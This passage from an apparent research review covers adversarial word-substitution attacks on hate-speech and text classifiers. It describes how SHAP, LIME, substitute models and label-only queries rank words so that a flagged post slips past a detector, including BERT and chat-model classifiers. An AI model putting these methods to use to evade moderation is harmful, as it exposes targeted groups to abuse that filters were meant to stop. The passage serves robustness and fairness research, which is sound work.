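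They tried this on an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, using four datasets of reviews, news and questions. The method made all four models more robust and their explanations more consistent between the original and altered text. The models also withstood attacks not used in their training better than models trained with the alternative methods. There was little sign that the method reduced accuracy on unaltered text. On short film reviews, the LSTM scored 84.40% with ordinary training, 82.32% with adversarial training on TextFooler examples and 84.79% with the new method.

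This study is closely relevant to the Florida study because it includes the same LSTM and CNN designs and its method deliberately makes a model rely on a few words. The models became harder to attack, so relying on a few words doesn't necessarily make a detector fragile. They probably became harder to attack because training also taught them which other words to treat the same way. However, none of the four datasets contains hate speech, and this may be harder to learn for insults than for film reviews. People keep inventing new insults, and a model can't learn to treat a word like "clown" as an insult until its training data includes that use.

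### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare versions of one detector that differ in a single respect. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 models on the digits, changing only the strength of a penalty, instead of comparing three unrelated models. For hate speech, a researcher could take DistilBERT and vary the share of adversarial examples in its training, or the γ in Chen and Ji's method. Repeating the series with an LSTM and a CNN would show whether the pattern depends on the type of network. Each version needs several training runs (Yoo and Qi used three), because two runs with the same settings can differ by a few points.

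The researcher should test every version with the same attack, posts, synonyms and limits on changed words and queries. The attack should start only from hateful posts that the detector flagged, and people should check that the altered posts are still hateful. BERT and RoBERTa swapped ranks when the attack changed, so the test needs at least two attacks. To learn whether explanations help the attacker, the researcher would also vary the order in which the attack changes words, using LIME's ranking in one run, a deletion-based ranking in another and a random order in a third.

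Explainability should be measured on the original posts, so that the measure doesn't depend on the attack. Researchers who build explainable hate-speech detectors already use several such measures. *X-MuTeST*, a multilingual benchmark, measures how much the words important to a model overlap with the words people marked as the reason for the label, and how much the model's prediction depends on them. In that study, training on the marked words improved both classification and explainability. The benchmark's posts and marked words would suit an attack study because a researcher could see whether an attack changed the words that make a post hateful or changed only other words.

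Comparing two detectors also takes many posts. If an attack succeeds about half the time, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes roughly 1,600 posts per detector, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Testing both detectors on the same posts would reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how often they fail on the same posts.

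## Necessary and sufficient words: what attributions reveal about a detector

LIME, SHAP and deletion importance each give a word a single score. That score may be high because changing the word would remove the flag, or because the flag would stay as long as the word did, even if the rest of the text changed. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measure these separately as necessity and sufficiency.

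The difference matters most for words that name a group of people. A good detector should flag "I hate" followed by a group's name partly because of the name, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. The name is therefore necessary, but it shouldn't be sufficient, because people often mention groups without attacking them.

### Two scores for each word

Take the invented sentence "Left-handers are useless", and suppose that two detectors both flag it. To find the necessity of "useless", a researcher makes 100 copies with something else in its place, such as "Left-handers are at the door", and counts how many lose the flag. To find its sufficiency, the researcher makes 100 copies that keep "useless" and change the rest, such as "This umbrella is useless", and counts how many keep the flag. With made-up counts, the results might be:

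| Word | A: necessity | A: sufficiency | B: necessity | B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "useless" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "left-handers" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Changing "useless" gets the post past detector A 90 times in 100. The same change works only 20 times in 100 against detector B, because "left-handers" is usually enough to trigger the flag by itself, so an attacker would do better to disguise the group's name. Detector B would also flag about 80% of harmless posts that mention left-handers, such as "Left-handers are meeting on Tuesday". An attacker could therefore swamp the moderators with false alarms by putting that word into many ordinary posts.

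Necessity doesn't measure an attack's success rate, though, because many of the copies that the detector stops flagging, such as "Left-handers are at the door", no longer insult anybody.

The formal definitions are

$$N=P\bigl(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'})=y'\mid c_i=a,\ f(c)=y\bigr)$$

$$S=P\bigl(f(c_{i\leftarrow a})=y\mid c_i=a',\ f(c)=y'\bigr)$$

Here a is the word at position i, a′ is a replacement, y means flagged and y′ means not flagged. Each c is a text similar to the original. Necessity, N, is the chance that a flagged c containing the word loses its flag when the word is replaced. Sufficiency, S, is the chance that an unflagged c without the word becomes flagged when the word is inserted.

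Making a fresh batch of copies for every word would be slow, so Balkır and colleagues change random groups of words at once. Each copy counts towards the necessity of the words it changes or the sufficiency of the words it keeps. A copy that changes k of a text's n words has a weight of 1/k for necessity and 1/(n − k) for sufficiency, which divides its contribution equally among the words involved. The researchers also drop the conditions to the right of the bar, so their published scores are closer to the simple counts for the left-handers than to the formulas.

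Using both scores helps when words are redundant. In the clown detector with two weights of 5.0, each insult has a deletion importance near zero but a sufficiency of 1, so an attacker can infer that both need to be changed.

### Writing the altered copies

Deleting words breaks a sentence's grammar, and a detector may react to that instead of to the missing words. If BERT fills the gaps, it often restores the original word, which makes predictable words look unimportant. Balkır and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, an early text generator, that fills each gap with one to seven words.

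They trained this generator on 130,430 comments that annotators had labelled harmless. A generator trained on all kinds of comments might write hateful text around a group's name. A good detector would flag that text, and the name would get a high sufficiency score even though the generated words caused the flag.

The method needs only the detector's decisions, so an attacker with label-only access could use it, but it takes many queries. The study's 120 test sentences required 66,120 altered copies, or about 550 each. Balkır and colleagues acknowledge that their scores could help someone find and exploit a detector's weaknesses, but they didn't try such an attack.

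They also tried a version that needs less computation, which replaces the chosen words with BERT's mask token. Average sufficiency scores changed by at most 0.01, but necessity scores fell, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19. This is probably because "I hate" followed by a mask token still looks like an attack, whereas "I hate surprises" doesn't.

### Group names in six detectors

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT detectors, one for hate speech and one for abuse of any kind on each of three datasets. They then took openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims from HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences for hate-speech detectors, and scored the group names in them. They also measured how often each detector flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups, using 45 per group.

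| Training data and label | Women: necessity | Women: sufficiency | Women: false alarms | Muslims: necessity | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
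| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

Five of the six detectors flagged most of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and only those five had a sufficiency above 0.7 for the word. Across the twelve pairs of detector and group, the correlation between sufficiency and false alarms is 0.95. This is a strong result, but the pairs come from only three datasets, so they are not twelve independent tests.

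SHAP and LIME predict the false alarms less well, with correlations of 0.76 for the average SHAP value and 0.62 for the average LIME score by the same calculation. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same value (0.39 and 0.37) in the two abuse detectors trained on the Founta and Davidson data, but one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. LIME's average score for the word was slightly negative in a detector that also flagged 78%, so an auditor who relied on LIME there would have concluded that the word played no part.

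Low necessity scores should predict a different mistake, because a detector that doesn't need a group's name can also flag abuse of people or things that hate-speech rules don't cover. The detector with the lowest necessity scores, trained on the Founta abuse labels, flagged 72% of insults to individuals and 37% of complaints about objects. The one with the highest, trained on the Vidgen hate labels, flagged none of either. The pattern is weaker for the detectors in between, since two with almost identical necessity scores flagged 28% and 61% of the insults to individuals. A detector trained to find abuse is also right to flag insults to individuals, so only its flags on complaints about objects are clearly mistakes.

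### What attributions show on false alarms

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa on 20,000 reader comments from news sites and used SHAP and integrated gradients to examine its decisions on another 4,000. Its accuracy on those 4,000 comments was 94%, but a model that flagged nothing would have scored 92%, because only 316 of them were toxic. The classifier caught 196 of the toxic comments and missed 120. It also flagged 118 harmless comments, so nearly four in ten of its flags were wrong.

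For toxic comments that the classifier caught, SHAP attributed most of the prediction to a few insults and emotionally charged words. For false alarms, it sometimes attributed the prediction to a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. One false alarm was a sarcastic remark about a politician looking down on voters. Integrated gradients spread the attribution over more words, which took in more of the context but made it harder to see what had driven the decision. For toxic comments that the classifier missed, the attributions were weak and scattered.

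Dhara and Sheth conclude that false alarms come from over-reliance on single triggers. Their examples fit this, but they chose a few representative cases and didn't count how many of the 118 false alarms had a single trigger. SHAP also attributed the classifier's correct predictions mainly to a few words, so a moderator who sees one word highlighted can't tell from that alone whether the flag is a mistake. Measuring the word's sufficiency would help by showing whether the classifier would flag it in otherwise harmless text.

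The threshold matters too, as it did for the harmless remark about the clown at the party. It may also explain a result in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors on machine-written text. One detector correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, most of which contained the word "gay". The problem didn't appear when the researchers reran the test on the original study's results, so they attribute it to the thresholds they had chosen. If they are right, a word can be sufficient to trigger a flag at one threshold but not at another, and an operator can create a bias just by lowering the threshold.

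### Why the same reliance is a bias and a weakness

Detectors learn to rely on group names because the names predict the label in their training data. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that 85% of the sentences in the HateXplain dataset that contained neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled as hate. A detector trained on such data can do well by treating the name as evidence of hate. It then unfairly flags members of the group who are talking about their own lives. Such training also does less to teach it to recognise attacks on the group that don't name it, so an attacker can weaken the evidence by referring to the group in some other way.

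Hartmann and colleagues found both kinds of error in five commercial moderation services. They ran SHAP on the services' mistakes and sorted a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by apparent cause. Neutral sentences flagged because of the group's name made up 6% to 27% of the false alarms, depending on the service. Slurs and swear words accounted for another 9% to 29%. Among the misses, 8% to 15% referred to the group by a term that the service didn't seem to recognise, and 19% to 28% were implicit hate, which often names no group and contains no slur. The sorting is partly interpretive, because the coders used the SHAP values to decide between causes.

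Swear words create the same two problems. A detector that treats a swear word as sufficient for hate speech flags friendly banter and posts that quote abuse to object to it. If the detector also treats the word as necessary, someone can delete it from a hateful post and avoid the flag without changing the message.

Some necessity is correct, because a hateful sentence about a group stops being hate speech when the group's name is replaced with "oranges". Even an ideal detector would therefore depend on that name, and an attacker could still try to disguise it. The remedy is for the detector to recognise more ways of referring to the group, since ignoring the group would only produce different mistakes.

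Newer detectors built on large language models seem much less prone to false alarms of this kind. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck. One flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group, far below the 78% common among the BERT detectors. Most of the differences between groups disappeared when Wang and Song compared sentences with identical wording.

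The group's name still affected what these models missed. When Wang and Song changed only the name in 421 sentence templates, the decision changed on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. The worst model missed attacks on women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same attacks on other groups, and often described them as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

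### Finding and reducing the reliance

Whether attributions can help to fix the problem is the subject of Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and three larger language models on comments that mention race, gender or religion. For each comment, they measured how much the model's confidence changed when another group's name replaced the original one. They then checked whether a high attribution on the name predicted a large change. For race, the correlations were:

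| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients (size) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Masking, which is close to deletion importance, did best of these on BERT. This isn't very surprising, because removing a name is similar to replacing it. Kernel SHAP did badly on both models. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, even the best correlation explains only about a tenth of the variation.

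The attributions still found biased decisions better than asking a language model to find them. Qwen3-4B labelled 86 of its own 4,000 decisions as biased, but the group's name affected those 86 less than the rest. When Wang and colleagues instead picked the half of the decisions with the largest gradients on the name, the average change in confidence was 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the other.

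Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the group names in a few hundred validation comments and measuring the change worked better and often used fewer resources. Wang and colleagues suspect that training a model to be fairer also alters how its attributions behave, which would make the numbers from two models incomparable. An auditor who has a list of group names can do the swap test and may not need an explanation. Attributions are more useful for finding words missing from the list.

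To reduce the reliance, Wang and colleagues added a penalty to training:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises high attributions on group names, and α sets their relative weight. With integrated gradients on BERT, this cut the difference in miss rates between comments about Black and white people from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the difference in false-alarm rates grew from 1.0 point to 3.3, even in the version chosen to keep that difference small. Results for other methods and groups were mostly favourable, and improvements were most consistent for miss rates.

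The penalty could hide the reliance without removing it, so Wang and colleagues repeated their search for biased decisions on the retrained models. Masking and most of the methods based on gradient size still worked. Explanations based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words, got much worse, especially when the training had penalised attention itself. An auditor should therefore use a different attribution method from the one used in training. Better explanations also don't guarantee a fairer detector. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2026) trained a model's attention to match the words people had marked as reasons, which improved its explanations a good deal but left most measures of fairness about the same.

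Wang and colleagues didn't attack their retrained models, so it isn't known whether the fairer ones are also harder to fool. The penalty could create a new weakness, because it lowers any attribution on a group's name, whether the name is sufficient or only necessary. A detector that has stopped reacting to "left-handers" will not flag the sentence about the Tuesday meeting, but it may also lose part of its basis for flagging "Left-handers are useless". Measuring Balkır and colleagues' two scores before and after the training would show which of these had happened.

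## Ranking words with SHAP, LIME or a substitute model

Several research groups have kept most of an importance-guided attack the same and mainly changed how it ranks words. Some used SHAP or LIME instead of deletion, and others took the ranking from a different model. They attacked classifiers of reviews, news, encyclopaedia articles and spam, but none of the datasets covered hate speech or toxicity. Their results can show whether a better ranking helps an attacker, but not how often it would get a hateful post past a detector.

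### SHAP and LIME in place of deletion

Chai, Liang and colleagues (2021) built an attack called XATA that scores words with a method such as LIME or SHAP and then replaces the important ones. They tested it on an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a CNN and BERT, using IMDB film reviews and reviews from Yelp and Amazon. XATA beat the existing attacks they compared it with, and it worked better with more advanced attribution methods such as SHAP. They conclude that researchers who improve explanations also help attackers. The abstract gives no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

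SHAP's more accurate scores help an attacker only if they change how the words are ranked. In the clown detector with two weights of 5.0, SHAP gives the insults much higher scores than deletion does, but both methods rank them ahead of "you", "are" and "a". The ranking can change when words interact. Suppose a detector flags a post for either insult alone and also responds slightly to "you". Deleting one insult then leaves the detector's score unchanged, so deletion ranks "you" first, while SHAP still ranks the insults first.

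Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT*, give figures for a similar change. Their baseline, BERT-Attack, ranks words by masking them one at a time. Their own version ranks them with LIME, and both attacks use BERT to suggest replacements. The target was a BERT classifier, with 1,000 texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Words per text | Accuracy before | After, masking | After, LIME | Similarity, masking | Similarity, LIME |
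|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Yelp | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1% | 6.1% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.1% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 0.81 | 0.65 |

LIME fooled the classifier more often on the two datasets with long texts and less often on the two with shorter ones. But on each dataset, the attack that fooled the classifier more often also produced texts less similar to the originals, so the differences may come from how much each attack changed the text rather than from the ranking. LIME also needed 29% to 91% more queries.

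AG News is the closest of the four to social media posts in length, and there LIME made the attack less successful.

### One SHAP ranking for a whole dataset

In 2023 a group at Wrocław University of Science and Technology published an attack that ranks words only once per dataset. *Rigorous Evaluation* (Gniewkowski, 2025), the lead author's doctoral thesis, describes the method and gives the full results.

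The group set aside a tenth of each test set, computed SHAP values for the words in those texts, and averaged each word's values to get a single ranking for the whole dataset. To attack a new text, the program takes the text's highest-ranked words and replaces them with WordNet synonyms, removes random letters from them, or deletes them. It does not change the names of people, places or organisations. An attack counts as successful if the classifier gets the altered text wrong and the text's similarity to the original, measured with sentence embeddings, is at least 0.95.

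The targets were BERT classifiers, with a Polish version of BERT for the two Polish datasets. The baselines were TextFooler and TextBugger, an attack that relies on small changes such as misspellings and look-alike characters. These are the success rates:

| Dataset | TextFooler | TextBugger | SHAP, synonyms | SHAP, letters removed | SHAP, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 16.68% | 17.46% | 2.27% | 4.25% | 2.99% |
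| Wiki PL (topics, Polish) | 0.34% | 2.56% | 2.94% | 9.45% | 10.80% |
| Enron (spam) | 0.72% | 0.89% | 0.72% | 1.50% | 1.33% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 4.33% | 4.39% | 4.28% | 11.89% | 12.22% |
| Multi Emo (sentiment, Polish) | 1.34% | 1.75% | 1.13% | 5.25% | 4.02% |

In 2023 the group reported beating TextBugger on four of the five datasets and TextFooler on three. According to the thesis's figures, the best SHAP version beats both methods on four datasets. The group also reported outperforming TextFooler by over 3,100% on Wiki PL, a set of Polish Wikipedia articles.

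That percentage is so large because TextFooler almost never succeeded. It fooled the classifier on 9 of the 2,657 test articles (0.34%), while SHAP with word deletion fooled it on 287. Dividing 287 by 9 gives about 32, so the reported 3,200% is the ratio of the two rates, and the actual increase is slightly below 3,100%. Nine more TextFooler successes would have halved the ratio, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 17 to 70. The difference in success rates, 10.5 percentage points, is more informative, and the SHAP attack still failed on 89% of the articles.

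Polish grammar may be one reason for TextFooler's low rate. *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages* (Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers developed most text attacks for languages with little inflection. Polish nouns and adjectives change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a synonym in its dictionary form often doesn't fit. The Wrocław attack gives each synonym the right ending, but its synonyms did slightly worse than TextFooler's on the Polish sentiment data, so grammar can't be the whole explanation.

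The similarity rule also favours the SHAP attack. Articles in Wiki PL average 186 words, so removing one or two barely changes the similarity score. The SHAP attack also collects many altered versions of a text and needs only one to pass, whereas TextFooler stops at its first success, which may score below 0.95.

### Gains from the replacements

The version of the SHAP attack that replaces words with synonyms is the fairest comparison with TextFooler, because both make the same kind of change. It beat TextFooler only on Wiki PL, tied on Enron and lost on the other three datasets. Most of the SHAP attack's wins came from removing letters or whole words, which TextFooler doesn't do.

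Gniewkowski also tested the ranking by running the synonym attack on AG News without it. The success rate rose from 2.27% to 9.13%, and the running time from 128 to 333 minutes. The SHAP ranking therefore saved about 60% of the time but lost three quarters of the successes. Limiting the attack to words near the top of the list makes it faster, but an attack on a 38-word news item also needs to target words that matter only in that item. Gniewkowski suggests in the thesis that separate SHAP values for each text would work better.

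TextFooler was faster than the SHAP attacks on some datasets. On IMDB, it took 7 minutes, compared with 35 for SHAP with synonyms and 12 for SHAP with letters removed. It was also faster on Enron and the Polish sentiment data.

Names explain much of the remaining gap on AG News. More than half of TextFooler's successes there changed a name. Without those, it would have succeeded on 8.08% of the items, close to the unranked synonym attack's 9.13%. Not changing names would matter more for hate speech. The software used to find names also labels nationalities and religious and political groups, so the attack would leave most of those group names unchanged. Balkır and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on such names, so the attack couldn't exploit one of their main weaknesses.

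The group also asked 70 people to compare original and altered AG News items, which produced 723 judgements. Participants thought the altered item belonged to a different class in 54% of cases for SHAP with word deletion (the method behind the 3,100% figure), 47% for SHAP with synonyms, 43% for TextFooler, 38% for SHAP with letters removed and 24% for TextBugger. Deleting a word probably changes the meaning of a long encyclopaedia article less. But most hateful posts are short, and deleting the insulting word may leave a post that is no longer hateful, so the detector would be right not to flag it.

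### Rankings on unseen texts

A ranking for a whole dataset has no score for words that don't appear in the texts used to build it. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, provide a check on how much this matters. They used a smaller version of Wiki PL with four topics, built the ranking from 40 articles, and attacked both those articles and 358 others. Besides BERT, they attacked two chat models that classified the articles from written instructions alone, OpenChat and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Removing letters from highly ranked words succeeded at these rates:

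| Target | The 40 ranked articles | The 358 unseen articles |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.00% | 10.89% |
| OpenChat | 12.50% | 0.28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.50% | 0.84% |

For GPT-4o-mini, these rates correspond to 5 successes among the 40 articles and 3 among the 358. The drop was much smaller on AG News, from 13.00% to 7.69%, perhaps because 100 short news items covered more of the words that mattered. GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about detectors built on newer ones.

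The choice of replacement mattered here too. With the same kind of ranking, synonyms fooled BERT on only 1.68% of the unseen Polish articles. After the group trained BERT on altered texts, the synonym attack's success fell to 0.28%, but removing letters still succeeded on 7.54%. BERT splits a misspelt word into different pieces from the correctly spelt one, and those pieces may not match any misspelling seen in training.

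The main purpose of the study was to push a text from its correct class A into a chosen wrong class B. The attack ranks each word by

$$\Delta S(w)=S_A(w)-S_B(w)$$

where S_A and S_B are the word's SHAP values for the two classes. A word with a high difference supports A without supporting B, so it is a good one to change. On AG News with BERT, this raised the average success rate for synonyms from 0.74% to 2.34%. With OpenChat it made almost no difference.

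For a detector with two classes, the formula ranks words in the same order as ordinary SHAP values. The two scores sum to 1, so a word that raises the hate score lowers the other score by the same amount, and the difference is twice the SHAP value. The formula could help against a detector with separate classes for hateful, offensive and harmless posts, because someone who wants a post to stay up may need it to be classified as harmless.

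The attack in *Targeting the Most Important Words* also avoids analysing each new text. It matched earlier attacks on sentiment classification and did better on a task with 20 labels. When it changed 40 words per text, it lowered accuracy by 6% more on average than earlier attacks, but many posts contain fewer than 40 words.

### A ranking learned from other data

An attacker can also rank words without querying the target model. In *Explain2Attack*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) trained a substitute model on reviews from a different source. To attack a classifier of IMDB film reviews, for example, they could train the substitute on Yelp business reviews.

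The substitute has two parts, a selector that picks k words from a review and a classifier that must predict the label from those words alone. Training adjusts the selector to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$I(Y;\,X_S),\qquad S=\mathcal{E}(X)$$

Here 𝓔 is the selector, X is the review, S is the set of k positions it picks, X_S is the words at those positions and Y is the label. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing those words reduces uncertainty about the label. Computing it exactly is impractical, so training maximises a lower bound on it. After training, the attacker discards the classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words of new texts.

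The selector learns which words predict the label in the substitute's data. It has no access to the target, so its word scores explain the target's predictions only if the target learned similar cues. The rest of the attack follows TextFooler and still queries the target to test replacements. These queries must return scores because, when no synonym changes the label, the attack keeps the one that lowers the target's score most.

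This comparison comes closest to changing only the ranking. Hossam and colleagues attacked BERT, a CNN and an LSTM on three sets of film reviews. The results for BERT, and for the other two models on the long IMDB reviews, were:

| Target and reviews | Accuracy before | After: TextFooler | After: Explain2Attack | Queries: TextFooler | Queries: Explain2Attack | Words changed: TextFooler | Words changed: Explain2Attack |
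|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 92.18% | 11.88% | 11.32% | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| BERT, short reviews | 89.97% | 13.59% | 13.34% | 181.6 | 184.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| CNN, IMDB | 87.32% | 0.60% | 0.61% | 444.0 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 88.78% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 500.2 | 440.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

Against BERT, the attack with the borrowed ranking succeeded 87.7% of the time on IMDB and 85.2% on the short reviews, compared with 87.1% and 84.9% for TextFooler. So an attacker can succeed about as often without the target's own word scores. But the attack changed more words than TextFooler in all eight pairings of model and dataset, including 57% more for the CNN on IMDB. This fits Yoo and colleagues' finding that a good ranking mainly limits how much of the text has to change.

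On IMDB reviews, skipping the deletion ranking saved 107 queries against BERT, 60 against the LSTM and 40 against the CNN. It should have saved about 215, because the reviews average 215 words. The attack probably used the difference to find replacements for the extra words. On the short reviews, which average 20 words and are closer to the length of a post, it saved 3 or 4 queries against the CNN and LSTM and needed slightly more against BERT.

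One of the study's measures can make changing more words look like an improvement. Hossam and colleagues divide the number of queries by the number of words changed and count a lower result as better. For the CNN on IMDB, the result falls from 76.6 to 44.5, but mostly because the attack changed more words. If it had changed 5.8 words, as TextFooler did, the result would have been about 70.

They also report only the best substitute dataset for each target. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which dataset was best and would have to use queries to find out. They found that the substitute's architecture also affected the attack's success, but left it to later work to determine when a ranking carries over from the substitute to the target.

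### Why a ranking can carry over

Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same cue words. If "clown" appears mostly in posts labelled hateful, any model trained on those posts can reduce its errors by treating the word as evidence of hate. Hartmann and colleagues found that most sentences in HateXplain with neutral terms for marginalised groups are labelled as hate, so most detectors trained on that dataset will probably react to those terms. Models that also start from the same pretrained language model, such as BERT, may fail to recognise some of the same synonyms.

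The two models don't have to give the same scores. Suppose an attacker trains a substitute for the clown detector and gets weights of 1.0 for "useless" and 1.2 for "clown", with a starting value of −1.5. The substitute gives "you are a useless clown" a score of 0.67, while the target gives it 0.82. Deletion importance on the substitute is 0.29 for "clown" and 0.24 for "useless", compared with 0.44 and 0.32 on the target. The order is the same, so the attacker knows to replace "clown" first.

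A finished text transfers from the substitute to the target less easily than a word ranking does. If the attacker changes "useless" to "hopeless", the substitute's score drops to 0.43 and it no longer flags the text. The target scores the same text at exactly 0.50 and still flags it. An attacker who uses the substitute only for the ranking would see this when testing the replacement on the target and move on to the next word, but if the attacker had to post the text without testing it, the target would flag the post.

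### Testing finished texts on other models

In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, Chiramal and Soh (2025) try to transfer finished adversarial texts from substitute models to a target model. They explain one transformer's decision with LIME, replace an important word with WordNet synonyms, and test the resulting texts on several other transformers that they control. If a text fools at least half of these substitutes, they try it on the target. All the models were sentiment classifiers, most of them trained on IMDB reviews.

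The main test used a single sentence, a short note about bankruptcy that ends with "Poor stability". Replacing "poor", the word LIME identified, gave 12 versions. Eleven of them fooled BERT, four fooled Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. The success rate averaged 33% over the four models and ranged from 0% to 92%, but a test on one sentence can't establish which end of that range is typical.

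The study's best example of transfer changes "poor" to "short". This version fooled two of three substitutes and then three more models, XLM-RoBERTa, Funnel and RoBERTa. But the first test had also included RoBERTa and Funnel. Only one of the 12 versions in that test fooled RoBERTa, which gave the wrong label with 91% confidence. Its confidence for the "short" version was 91.4%, so this is almost certainly the same version, and the example therefore shows the most successful of 12 attempts. XLM-RoBERTa's confidence in the wrong label was only 50.2%, so a slightly different threshold would have reversed the result.

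It is also unclear how much LIME contributed, because the study doesn't compare its ranking with another one. A reader asked for the most negative word in the note would probably also choose "poor". Much of the attack's success came from the replacements, and some of them changed the meaning. In another example, a loan applicant's "poor" credit history becomes a "short" one, which is a different and usually less serious problem. One of the 12 versions in the main test fooled a model just by changing the capital P to lowercase.

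Testing on several substitutes helps only if they share weaknesses with the target. If each model failed on different texts, fooling two of three substitutes would not help predict whether a text would fool a fourth model. The overlap can vary greatly. In Jin and colleagues' results, texts that fooled one model usually failed against others on long film reviews but often worked on short sentence pairs.

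### When a borrowed ranking misleads

A substitute model's ranking is unlikely to work on the target if the two models rely on different words. In the made-up example "Left-handers are useless", an attacker who used detector A as a substitute for detector B would start by changing "useless", which rarely works against B. The attacker would then have to change a second word in a three-word sentence, and readers might no longer get the message.

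Detectors with the same architecture can differ in how much a group's name affects their output. Balkır and colleagues' six detectors were all BERT models, yet "Muslims" had twice the sufficiency in the one trained on the Founta abuse labels as in the one trained on the Davidson abuse labels. An attacker using a substitute with the right architecture but the wrong training data could therefore misjudge how much a group's name matters to the target.

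Sentiment may also be an unusually easy case for transfer. Words such as "excellent" and "boring" mean much the same in reviews of films and restaurants, so a substitute trained on Yelp can rank the words of an IMDB review. Insults vary more between communities and change faster. If "clown" became an insult after the substitute's training data was collected, the substitute would rank it as low as "you" and "are", while a more recently trained target might flag a post because of it. Implicit hate is harder still, because its meaning depends on how the words combine, and a selector trained to find a few telling words may find none.

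An attacker can reduce these problems by training the substitute on the target's own decisions, as the original HateBench study did for commercial detectors. The substitute then learns the target's behavior directly, but the attacker has to query the target to collect those decisions, so using a substitute saves fewer queries.

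## LimeAttack: estimating word importance from labels alone

Most of the attacks described so far use the target's confidence score, but an ordinary social media user sees at most whether a post stays up. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to rank a text's words from such decisions alone. Their comparison of LIME with deletion when the score is visible is some of the best evidence on how much explanation tools help an attacker.

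### Why deleting one word isn't enough

Suppose the clown detector has a starting value of −1 instead of −2, which makes it quicker to flag posts. The threshold is still 0.5. For "you are a useless clown", it gives these results:

| Insults left in the post | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | Yes |
| "Clown" only | 0.73 | Yes |
| "Useless" only | 0.62 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.27 | No |

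Deleting "clown" lowers the score by 0.30 and deleting "useless" lowers it by 0.19, so an attacker who sees the scores can still rank the words. With only the label, the attacker can't tell either insult from "you" by deleting one word at a time, because the text stays flagged after each deletion. The flag disappears only when the attacker deletes both insults.

Earlier label-only attacks avoided this problem by starting from a heavily altered text. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) first finds a version that the model mislabels, then moves it back towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Zhu and colleagues start from the original text instead, objecting that the earlier approach uses many queries to undo unnecessary changes and that its result depends on a random starting point.

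### Masking several words at once

LimeAttack makes copies of the text with random combinations of words masked, gets the target's label for each one, and fits LIME's linear model to the labels. The clown post has 32 possible copies, including the one with nothing masked. The detector flags all 16 copies that contain "clown" and 8 of the 16 that don't, so the word raises the share of flagged copies by 0.50. "Useless" also raises it by 0.50. The detector flags 12 of the 16 copies with "you" and 12 of the 16 without it, so the difference for "you" is zero. If all the copies count equally, these differences are exactly the coefficients of LIME's linear model.

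The labels therefore separate the two insults from the other words, but they can't show that "clown" has the larger weight, because either insult alone is enough for the model to flag the text.

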